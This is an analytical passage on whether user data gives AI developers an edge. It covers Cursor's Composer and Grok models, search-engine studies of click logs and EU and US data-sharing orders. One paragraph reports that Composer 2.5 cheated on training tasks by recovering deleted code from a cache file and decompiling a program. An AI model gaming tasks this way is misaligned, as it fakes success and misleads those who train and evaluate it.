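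CursorBench tasks come from real work and differ a lot from public ones. The median request is 390 characters long and requires changes to 181 lines of code. In the public tests, the median descriptions are 1,185 to 3,055 characters long, and the two SWE-bench sets need changes to only 7 to 10 lines. In one CursorBench task, an engineer reports in a sentence that a job fails even though two of its attempts succeeded, and points to a piece of code. The fault is in a separate tool that had translated the code.

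This is good evidence that real prompts are valuable, but the prompts came from Cursor's own engineers, so any AI company whose staff use its coding agent could build a similar test without customer data. Cursor's researchers also chose their training tasks to match the most common uses of the product. Customer logs presumably helped with that, although a modest sample is enough to estimate how common each use is.

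CursorBench is also relevant to the theory that a data lead lasts only while new tasks give models more to learn. Cursor updates the test as its engineers give the agent harder work, and the typical task in the third version is more than twice as big as in the first. People's requests seem to have been growing fast, at least in programming.

Composer 2.5 started from the same version of Kimi. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the model's improvement to more training, harder tasks and new methods, and does not mention customers' reactions. Composer had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Composer 2.5 cheated on these tasks too, once by recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file and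 once by decompiling a program to reconstruct a missing component.

Cursor also gave the model specific criticism without involving a user. When Composer made a mistake in the middle of a long task, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point. If Composer called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools. The hint changed what the model was likely to do next, and Cursor then trained it to behave that way without the hint. This resembles the rewrites that Jin and colleagues guided with users' complaints, except that the company supplies the complaint.

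The results were strong for a company of Cursor's size. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding agents from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its maker's own harness and at a high effort setting. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the average task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7. Cursor had one of the largest collections of coding sessions in the world, but its published training method depends mainly on an open model, a lot of computing power and tasks that other companies could also generate.

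### Grok 4.5 and trillions of tokens of Cursor data

Cursor's data played a bigger part in Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026, and was used in a different way. Cursor built the model with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and sessions in which developers worked with agents. Engineers first pretrained a new model and then, as Cursor explained on its forum, continued training it on this data. Musk had announced the underlying model in May and wrote that engineers had added "a lot of Cursor data" in supplementary training, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

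So the data was used mainly as text for the model to predict. The model could learn from it how a programmer phrases a request, what an agent reads before changing a file and what happens after a failed test. Nothing in these accounts suggests that users' reactions served as rewards, as they had in Composer's live training, so a complaint would have been treated like the rest of the transcript.

Even two or three trillion tokens would be a third to a half of Olmo 3's pretraining run. The amount of distinct text was probably much smaller, because an agent reads the same files repeatedly.

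Grok 4.5 was competitive with the best models but not clearly ahead of them. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, it solved 62% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 66.1% for Anthropic's Fable and 64.3% for GPT-5.5. It came first on SWE Marathon, a test of longer jobs, with 29% against 26% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable. Axios' *Scoop* reports that SpaceXAI claimed to beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and newest. Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8.

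Cursor's data was far from the only thing that had changed, however:

- **Size.** The new base model had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the one that had been answering Grok's users, according to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* (2026).
- **Computing power.** SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a larger model with SpaceXAI, probably this one, with ten times as much computing power.
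- **Staff.** The team behind Composer worked on a Grok model for the first time, and brought its training methods along.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on hundreds of thousands of tasks. Groups of agents built many of the environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months.
- **Other data.** The mix included science and mathematics problems, research papers and office work. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* also mentions investment in data filtering.

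To find out how much the Cursor data contributed, the engineers would have to train the same model again without it and compare the two, which researchers call an ablation. Neither company has published one. Repeating the full training would be extremely expensive, but a comparison on a smaller model would be affordable and fairly informative. Without an ablation, Grok 4.5's results are compatible with the data having contributed a lot or very little.

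Grok 4.5's score on CursorBench, one of the more useful tests, was also unreliable. Cursor had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in the training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage. The company disclosed the mistake, left the score out of its comparison and said the exact effect was unclear.

Cursor's customers could use other companies' models, so many of its sessions contain answers written by Claude and GPT models. Cursor's descriptions of the dataset don't make clear whether the engineers removed those answers. If they didn't, some of the data's value would come from distilling other companies' models. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by an analyst at the market research firm IDC, points out that Cursor could supply a large, concentrated stream of answers from OpenAI's models for training Grok, but adds that nobody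 has accused Cursor itself of misusing them.

### Evidence from the next two models

Grok's later versions offer some indirect evidence, because the companies said what they had changed. Grok 4.6, released in August, had the same base model as Grok 4.5 but scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, five points higher, according to gmagazine. That tied it with GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest widely available model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* attributes the improvement to a longer supplementary training run with "curated model-generated data", high-quality engineering data and a better training recipe. The engineers then had Grok 4.5 rewrite the fine-tuning examples and filtered out the faulty ones. Some of the engineering data may have come from Cursor's customers, but the company didn't say so, although it had promoted their data as a selling point a month earlier.

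Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that SpaceX credited a new base model and a longer course of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Cursor describes the new base as larger, and published these scores:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
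| DeepSWE 1.1 (software) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long jobs at the command line) | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey (legal work) | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Grok 4.7 ran at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6 on most of these tests, so part of its gain may come from spending longer on each task.

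Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 by more than five points on CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions. If Cursor's logs had given Grok a large and exclusive advantage, it should have been most visible in programming, and above all on this benchmark. Grok's clearest leads were instead in legal work and electrical engineering, which it can hardly have learned from programmers' sessions. These results are evidence against the data being decisive, but weaker evidence against its being useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI have large coding products and logs of their own. All three companies may have had enough of this data for it to help each of them without setting any apart.

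A commentator quoted by MBI Deep Dives predicted that xAI could use Cursor's data to overtake OpenAI. By September, xAI's Grok 4.7 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cursor's own test and roughly level with it on the other two programming tests in the table, but OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

User data may also be becoming less useful for training. Cursor said that for Grok 4.5 it had to design problems so difficult that the best models failed at them, because "existing tasks stop teaching them anything new". Customers mostly give an agent work they expect it to manage, so their sessions are useful for learning what people want but are a poor source of problems beyond the model's current ability. A company can look for sessions that went wrong, and a large company will have more of them. But Cursor has one of the best collections to search, and it still chose to create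 most of its hard problems artificially.

### What SpaceX paid for

In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in which SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. Cursor also got access to SpaceX's chips. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor had been in talks with investors who valued it at more than $50 billion, and that it reportedly dropped the funding round because of the deal. SpaceX exercised its option on 16 June and closed the all-share purchase on 14 August, according to tbreak.

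On 25 May, three weeks before SpaceX took up the option, Musk announced that Cursor data was already in the new Grok model. SpaceX therefore didn't have to own Cursor to train on a great deal of its data. Ownership secured the future supply of data, brought in Cursor's customers, staff and product, and kept all of these from other bidders.

The prices also suggest that SpaceX didn't pay much extra to own data that was especially valuable to an AI developer. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion in any case, so ownership cost it a further $50 billion. That is about what the investors thought Cursor was worth, and they weren't planning to train Grok on Cursor's logs, though they may have had a sale of this kind in mind when they set their own price. The $10 billion is the closest thing to a price for the collaboration itself, but it covered the work of Cursor's researchers as well as the data,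 and probably some compensation for the abandoned funding round.

SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor also hurt the supply of data. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, given its experience with Musk's companies. IDC notes that Musk has acknowledged under oath that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs. Programmers could still connect OpenAI's models to Cursor through their own accounts, and Anthropic continued to supply Claude.

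Cursor's own models have become less prominent. In July the company promised to keep Composer 2.5 and to release new models of the same size. In August its website's model menu listed both Grok and Composer, but by November the site's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok. Cursor's announcements of Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 don't describe any live training, so the five-hour loop may have been used only for the smaller models.

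Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the agent harness that had made it popular. Granda had warned that steering customers towards Grok could drive them away. If customers who came for the choice of models leave, SpaceX will have fewer sessions to train on, including fewer that use rivals' models.

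## Evidence from search engines

SpaceX and Cursor haven't published a comparison of Grok trained with and without Cursor's data, but economists have made this kind of comparison for search engines, which have learned from exclusive usage data for about 25 years. When someone clicks on a search result, the search engine can record which page they chose for that query. Google has about 90% of the worldwide search market, so it collects far more of these records than its rivals, which have had almost no access to Google's.

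### Cliqz with part of its log removed

A search engine combines an index of web pages, a ranking algorithm and a log of the pages that earlier users clicked for each query. Rival search engines usually differ in all three, which makes it hard to tell how much the log matters. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, isolated the log's effect using Cliqz, a small privacy-minded search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz kept its index and algorithm fixed and produced results using 12 amounts of its log, from all of it down to a thousandth.

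Cliqz took a week of searches by a panel of German users, ordered the queries from most to least common and split them into five groups. The researchers drew 1,000 queries at random from each group. Queries in the top group came up 72 times a week on average, and those in the bottom group about once. Nearly 600 people then rated the first five results from Cliqz, Google and Bing for 493 of these queries on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which search engine had produced which. The supplement to Klein and colleagues' paper gives the ratings and estimates how much Cliqz's rating fell when it had less of its query log.

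| Queries | Share of searches | Cliqz | Bing | Google | Cliqz's loss with half its log | Cliqz's loss with a fifth of its log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Popular | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Less popular | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Rare | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Rarest | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

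On popular queries, Cliqz was nearly as good as Google, and it would have been nearly as good with half the data. On the two rarest groups of queries, which made up 74% of searches, it was far behind, and its results were still improving with more data when it reached the limit of its log. Klein and colleagues conclude that rare queries explain the overall differences in quality between the search engines, and that more data on these queries would improve a small engine.

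The size of the improvement from more data is uncertain. For the rarest queries, using all of Cliqz's log instead of half added 0.31 points, and Google was a full point ahead. If every further doubling added as much, Cliqz would have needed roughly ten times its log to catch up. But Cliqz could only test smaller logs, and Klein and colleagues leave open whether it could ever have matched Google.

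Cliqz's method of shrinking its log may also exaggerate the effect on rare queries. To simulate having half the data, for example, it halved each page's click count and rounded down. A page that only one person had clicked therefore disappeared from the log even at the 90% level, whereas nine out of ten such pages would remain if a tenth of the clicks were removed at random. But Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller logs, and because a log that is really smaller would also be noisier. Nobody has measured whether the error from rounding is larger than the errors in the opposite direction.

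The 74% figure depends on the size of the panel, because a larger search engine has a smaller share of rare queries. A query that comes up once a week among Cliqz's users may come up thousands of times a week at Google. On Bing, 38.7% of searches in a year were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times.

Klein and colleagues also answer the sceptics' point that Google overtook Yahoo with less data. Yahoo sorted websites by hand, and Google's original algorithm ranked pages by the links between them, so neither relied on users' clicks. The researchers argue that data began to protect the leader only when Google started using its click logs in 2001. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the theory that such markets tip towards monopoly, and the German finance ministry funded the work. Two days after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

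### What a doubling is worth to Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the effect of more data on a much larger follower, Bing, using search logs that Microsoft gave them. They measured quality by the click-through rate, defined as the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. They sampled 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and followed them from January 2022 to January 2023 as searches accumulated.

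Comparing a query's early searches with its later ones would be misleading because different people make them. Someone who searches for a news event on the first day probably wants to read about it, while someone searching a month later may only be checking the date. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only changes in the click-through rate that came from Bing ranking a different page first. This method assumes that more data affects clicks only through the results and their order.

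They fitted the curve

r(n) = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where *n* is the number of earlier searches for the same query, α is the starting rate, β is how much data helps, and θ determines how quickly the gains shrink. If θ were 0, each search would add as much as the one before. If θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, α + β ln(n), and each doubling of the data adds the same amount. Their estimate of θ was 0.95, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance.

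They estimated β at 0.0056, so on the logarithmic curve a doubling adds 0.0056 × ln(2), or about 0.4 percentage points, which is about four more clicks on the top result per 1,000 searches. With θ at 0.95, the curve is slightly steeper, and a doubling from Bing's present size adds about 0.6 points.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the American desktop market, which they studied, Google and Bing together have about nine times Bing's data, or a little over three doublings. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling adds 0.4 points, so the combined data would add about 1.3 points. The slightly steeper curve gives about two points. A company with a hundredth of the leader's data would be only 2.6 points behind on the logarithmic curve.

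On this logarithmic curve, a tenfold lead in data is worth 1.3 points whether the leader has a million searches or a trillion. That doesn't fit either side's account very well, since sceptics expect a data lead to fade once both companies have collected enough, and supporters of the flywheel expect it to grow. Keeping the lead takes more and more searches, because the leader has to collect ten for each one its rival collects.

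Better results would also win Bing very few users. Allcott and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 2,354 Americans and paid some of them to use Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, they reversed the order of Bing's results. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points. That drop could have been chance, though the true effect might be as large as nine points. When the researchers simulated giving Google's data to Bing, Google's share stayed at 88.9% and consumers gained about one cent each per year.

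Google's share depended much more on habit and users' unfamiliarity with Bing than on Google's data. Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing when the researchers asked them to choose a search engine. But of those who had accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept using it afterwards without further payment. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort. Giving Bing access to Google's data as well would add another 0.1 points.

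They call the analysis of data "more speculative" than the rest of their work. They used only new queries, so the estimates for very popular ones are extrapolations. The main version of the analysis ignores what Bing learns about one query from similar ones, although including this gave similar results. They also do not model how Google might respond to a data-sharing rule. In a summary for the competition-policy site ProMarket, they add that the analysis of data sharing relies on observational data, which limits what they can say about causes.

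Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. Microsoft supplied the logs but had no right to review the paper. The result supports Google's long-standing argument that extra data adds little, and it goes against the interests of Microsoft, which would clearly benefit from forced data sharing.

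### Why the studies favour different policies

Klein and colleagues support making Google share its data, while Allcott and colleagues expect little from it. They disagree largely because they have different rivals in mind. On the rarest queries, raters scored Bing only 0.24 points below Google and Cliqz a full point below. Both studies therefore suggest that Bing, the second-largest search engine, already has enough data to do nearly as well as Google. Sharing would help a company like Cliqz much more, because its data would have to double many times to match Google's, while Bing's would have to double three times.

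The two studies also measured different things. Klein and colleagues tested the quality of results and never observed anyone choosing a search engine. They call data sharing necessary but not sufficient for competition, since Google also has its brand and its default placement on phones. Allcott and colleagues studied what happens after quality improves, and found that most people never learn of it. A small engine probably needs both good results and some way to get people to try it. Klein and colleagues note that Bing's market share barely moved after it added ChatGPT in February 2023, and suggest this as a test of how much algorithms matter compared with data. Given Allcott and colleagues' results, another explanation is that Google's users didn't try the new Bing.

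### Borrowing the leader's suggestions

Companies can also benefit from what a market leader has learned without seeing the leader's data. *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) studies a Chinese technology company whose app suggests ways to complete a search as the user types. About 100 million people a month used this feature, but the company was much smaller in search than the market leader. It ranked suggestions from the leader's autocomplete service together with its own. In a 108-day experiment on 2.3 million people, it removed the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen portion of the users.

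Users without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. Lei and colleagues estimate that 10% fewer clicks on suggestions leads to 1.85% fewer clicks on the top search result, which implies that these users clicked on the top result a little under 1% less often. Heavy users were affected more than light users.

The loss also shrank, from 8% to 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last three or four. The improvement was greatest for queries on which the company had gathered more searches of its own, which suggests that its system was learning to work without the leader's suggestions. Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on those suggestions had slowed this learning. They checked whether users had got used to the change, or whether unhappy users had left, and found that neither explained the improvement.

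This is real-world evidence for Hagiu and Wright's warning that a follower that can expect to get the leader's data has less reason to build up its own. It also shows that a large follower can replace about half of what it borrowed within four months. But that follower had tens of millions of users to learn from, and a startup would take longer.

### Orders to share search data

In August 2024 an American court ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in search, so AI companies could be eligible. Mehta also banned exclusive contracts, but allowed Google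 to go on paying Apple and others to feature its search engine.

If Allcott and colleagues are right, Mehta chose the weaker of two remedies. They estimate that Google's share would fall by 15 points if Bing were the default everywhere for two weeks and people were then asked to choose. They did not study companies much smaller than Bing, which the order might still help.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to stop Google's payments to Apple and others. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, arguing that competing on merit can never break antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For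 Search Appeal* reports. They are also still arguing over how to carry out the order, and Google complains that the government is asking for more than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already obliges Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair terms. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but almost nobody wanted it. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, uses the European Commission's published reasoning to explain why. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, and the data was 4.5 months old on average when it arrived. The 30-user rule removed more than 90% of distinct queries, which were the rare ones on which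 Cliqz had most to gain.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google in detail what it must share. The Commission's guide to the decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, describes the new method of protecting privacy. Google must remove names, account details and exact times, and leave out queries that are very long or contain rare terms such as street addresses. Each remaining user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. A query that only one person typed can therefore be included if its words are common enough, but some rare queries will still be missing.

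Companies whose AI chatbots search the web can apply for the data, although Google had refused to allow this. An applicant must have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. It must pay a price based on Google's cost of sharing the data and pass yearly audits, and it can have the data for at most five years. It may use the data to understand queries better and to find better pages for its chatbot to read, but not to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically.

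The five-year limit and the delay of at least seven days before data is shared are meant to push recipients to develop their own technology. The Chinese experiment suggests it is sensible to worry that they otherwise might not. The low price is more debatable, because in Rhodes and colleagues' model a large firm keeps gathering data if its rivals pay enough for it. The Commission replies that Google will share only part of its data and none of its algorithms, so Google still has every reason to innovate.

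Google must start sharing data with rivals in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google challenged the order in court on 29 September, warning of "irreversible harm", as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports. It also asked the court to suspend the order during the case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). If sharing goes ahead, economists will be able to see how a leader's data affects a small rival that has never had it, which they could not learn from Cliqz or Bing.

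### How far search resembles AI

Compared with its effect on search engines, a large user base probably helps less with ordinary chatbot requests and may help more with difficult new kinds of work.

The effect may be smaller in chat, mainly because a model can learn something more general from a conversation than a search engine can from a click. A click shows which page suits one query and others like it. Cliqz, for example, could use clicks for "Lady Gaga hits" to answer "Lady Gaga best hits", but not to answer questions about tax forms. A language model uses the same weights for every request, so training on the shop owner's complaint about missing dates might also improve its scripts for hospital records or train timetables. Similarly, InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in languages that hardly appeared in its training data.

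A language model can apply what it learns from one conversation to other requests. A single conversation is therefore more useful than a single click, but having an enormous number of them adds less. A search engine needs clicks on each rare query or a similar one, while an AI company needs only enough examples to teach the general lesson, and a company with a tenth of the users will usually have those too. Its model has also learned a great deal from pretraining on public text. With 1% of its log, Cliqz returned nothing for half of the queries in the rating sample, whereas a language model can produce an answer to a request that nobody has made before, though the answer may be wrong.

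Some requests to AI models resemble rare searches. For example, a model can't learn what an obscure customs office wants in box 14 of its form by practicing on other forms. If the answer isn't in public text, the company whose users have filled in the form has an advantage much like Google's. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much of AI use consists of such requests.

Rivals can also replace chat data more easily than search data. Klein and colleagues needed nearly 600 people to rate results for 493 queries, so a search engine could not realistically pay people to judge every rare query. An AI company needs far fewer judgements, because what a model learns from them carries over to other requests.

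Clicks are better feedback than most of what chatbot users provide. People click the top result in almost a quarter of Bing searches, whereas chatbot users rarely say whether an answer was good. A chatbot company therefore needs many more conversations than a search engine needs searches to collect the same amount of feedback, which favours companies with many users. Coding assistants are closer to search engines in how often they get feedback.

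Allcott and colleagues' curve describes how Bing improves at a fixed task, whereas people keep asking AI models to do harder work, which can preserve a data lead. Mistakes also do less harm in search. If Bing ranks the wrong page first, the user can look at the second result, but one wrong step can make an agent's whole task fail.

Language models may also have made clicks less useful in search itself, because a search engine that can interpret an unfamiliar query relies less on data from earlier users who typed the same words. Cliqz's data is from 2020 and Bing's ends in January 2023, just before Bing added ChatGPT, so both studies may overstate how useful click logs are today.

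The search evidence on whether better quality attracts users is harder to apply to AI. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used the search engine that came with their browser and hardly reacted when its results got worse. Companies that pay for AI models compare them and often use several at once, so a better model probably wins customers faster than a better search engine does. That strengthens the fourth claim in the flywheel argument, but it also means the leader's customers will leave quickly when a rival overtakes it.

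Ordinary chatbot users may behave more like people who search. About 60% of people in the EU have an Android phone. If most of them use whichever assistant comes with it, Google will get their conversations even if its model is no better than the others. The Commission's other July decision requires Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android phones as its own Gemini, for example by letting people start them with a spoken command.

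## How companies with fewer users keep up

Anthropic makes the model that Artificial Analysis ranks first, though by one estimate it has less than a quarter as many users as OpenAI, which has the most. If the data flywheel were the strongest force in the AI market, OpenAI would be expected to have the best model by now.

### Users and model quality

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects the companies' own user counts, which are hard to compare because OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, Google and Meta report monthly users of their assistants, and Anthropic publishes no total. The article also gives estimates for May 2026 from the research firm Sensor Tower, which applied one method to every app.

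The scores below come from version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model a score of 65, the highest so far. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. The scores for Meta and SpaceXAI are upper limits, based on the launch of this version in late October, when no model from a company other than OpenAI or Anthropic scored above 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

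| Company and assistant | Company's own count | Sensor Tower, monthly users in May 2026 | Best index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 1.1 billion | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google, Gemini | 1 billion a month (August 2026) | 662 million | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Meta, Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | – | 50 or less (October) |
| Anthropic, Claude | None published | 245 million | 65 (Fable 5.2) |
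| SpaceXAI, Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | – | 50 or less (October) |

OpenAI's user count probably includes some people twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in Chatterji and colleagues' study that says OpenAI identifies logged-out visitors by browser cookies, so a person with two devices can count as two users. This matters more to advertisers than to engineers, because double counting doesn't change how useful a message is for training.

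Without Anthropic, ranking the companies by users would give much the same order as ranking them by quality, as the flywheel argument predicts. Money and chips could also explain this, since the companies with the most users tend to have plenty of both. Meta fits this pattern less well. It quickly reached a billion users by putting its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, but in October 2026 its models were at least eight points behind the leader.

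Quality also changes much faster than user numbers do. Google's best score rose from 50 to 60 in three weeks when it released a new model. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 23 points more than Grok 4.3 on an older version of the index. That brought it within two points of the leader, although Grok had about a tenth of ChatGPT's users. Slow changes in user numbers can't easily explain rankings that change every month, although a new model may draw on data that took a year to collect.

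There are several reasons not to make too much of Anthropic's first place. On GDPx, SemiAnalysis's own test of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they thought it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 is also the most expensive model that Artificial Analysis lists, at $26.54 per task, while OpenAI's models give the best score at most price levels. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, according to figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so OpenAI has a strong reason to make its models cheap. And the index hardly tests the everyday questions that make up most of ChatGPT's traffic. If OpenAI's logs mainly improve its answers about recipes and relationships, these rankings would not show it.

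So the two companies are roughly level, with each ahead on some tests. This still counts somewhat against the flywheel argument, because a company with more than four times as many users should have a clearer lead.

The evidence is mixed on the last part of the loop, in which a better model attracts more users. The News in Data quotes an estimate that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users to 157 million in the year to August 2026, and Claude's reputation for programming presumably helped. But most people seem to choose a chatbot much as they choose a search engine, and ChatGPT also grew while Anthropic's models led the index in August, October and November. It went from 900 million weekly users in February to 1.2 billion in the autumn, and from roughly 60 million paying users to more than 100 million.

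### The kind of user

The usual reply to the table is that the number of users is the wrong measure, because Anthropic's early bet on programming, which MBI Deep Dives credits for much of the company's success, brought it users whose data is unusually valuable. A programmer who works with an agent all afternoon leaves a long record of attempts, error messages and corrections, while a person who asks for a recipe leaves almost nothing. On this view, user data does give a training advantage, but its size depends on hours of difficult work, not on the number of people.

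This is plausible, but the numbers don't clearly favour Anthropic. Much professional use of Claude goes through business accounts and the API, whose data Anthropic may not train on by default. ChatGPT's consumer plans receive about 100 million messages about programming a day, and OpenAI also has Codex. The argument depends on how many agent sessions each company may train on, and neither publishes that number.

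The alternative explanation is that user data of any kind matters little at present, and that Anthropic is ahead because of its methods, staff or choice of training tasks. Four kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two explanations.

If training on users' data helps, a model should be strongest at the tasks its users bring to it. Artificial Analysis's October results only partly support this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0, a private programming test, by four points. It also led HLE-Diamond by four points, but that test is a set of very hard exam questions, which programmers' sessions are very unlikely to have taught it to answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, which presumably has far fewer coding customers than Anthropic, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench is public, though, so developers can prepare for it.

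The timing of Anthropic's gains could also help show whether programmers' data matters. Anthropic changed its default for training on users' data in autumn 2025, and Claude Code took off that December. If the data matters, Anthropic's lead should have widened in programming but not in other subjects, starting with about the first models it trained after that. Anthropic could check this easily, but outsiders would need to know which data went into which model.

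If programmers leave Cursor because it now favours Grok, SpaceXAI will lose data about programming but not about law or electrical engineering. If Grok's scores then fell only in programming, that would support the idea that the kind of user matters.

The most convincing evidence would come from training the same model with and without the coding logs and comparing the results. Several companies have probably done this with a small model, but they have good reasons to keep the results private, whatever they are.

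### How far open models trail

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer, so its developer never sees most of what people do with it. Many of these developers also run chatbots and have some logs from them, but they still give up more interaction data than anyone else. If that data were essential, they should be falling steadily behind.

The latest estimates of the gap between open-weight models and the leader disagree. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. It was three points behind the leader. A few days later, Artificial Analysis replaced that version with the current one, which put Kimi 12 points behind the leader and 11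 behind GPT-6 Astra. The best models whose weights people could already download were 26 points behind the leader, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Kimi had not changed in those few days. The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. The new version is also harder, which spreads out the scores. Either difference could account for the wider gap, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

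The gap looks small when measured in time. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that Kimi took 93 days to match a level that an American closed model had reached, on a separate Artificial Analysis scale that tracks progress over time. A 12-point gap is compatible with a three-month gap because the leaders are improving quickly. The top score on the index rose by about seven points between late October and mid-November, which would put Kimi about 19 points behind Fable 5.2 if its own score has stayed the same.

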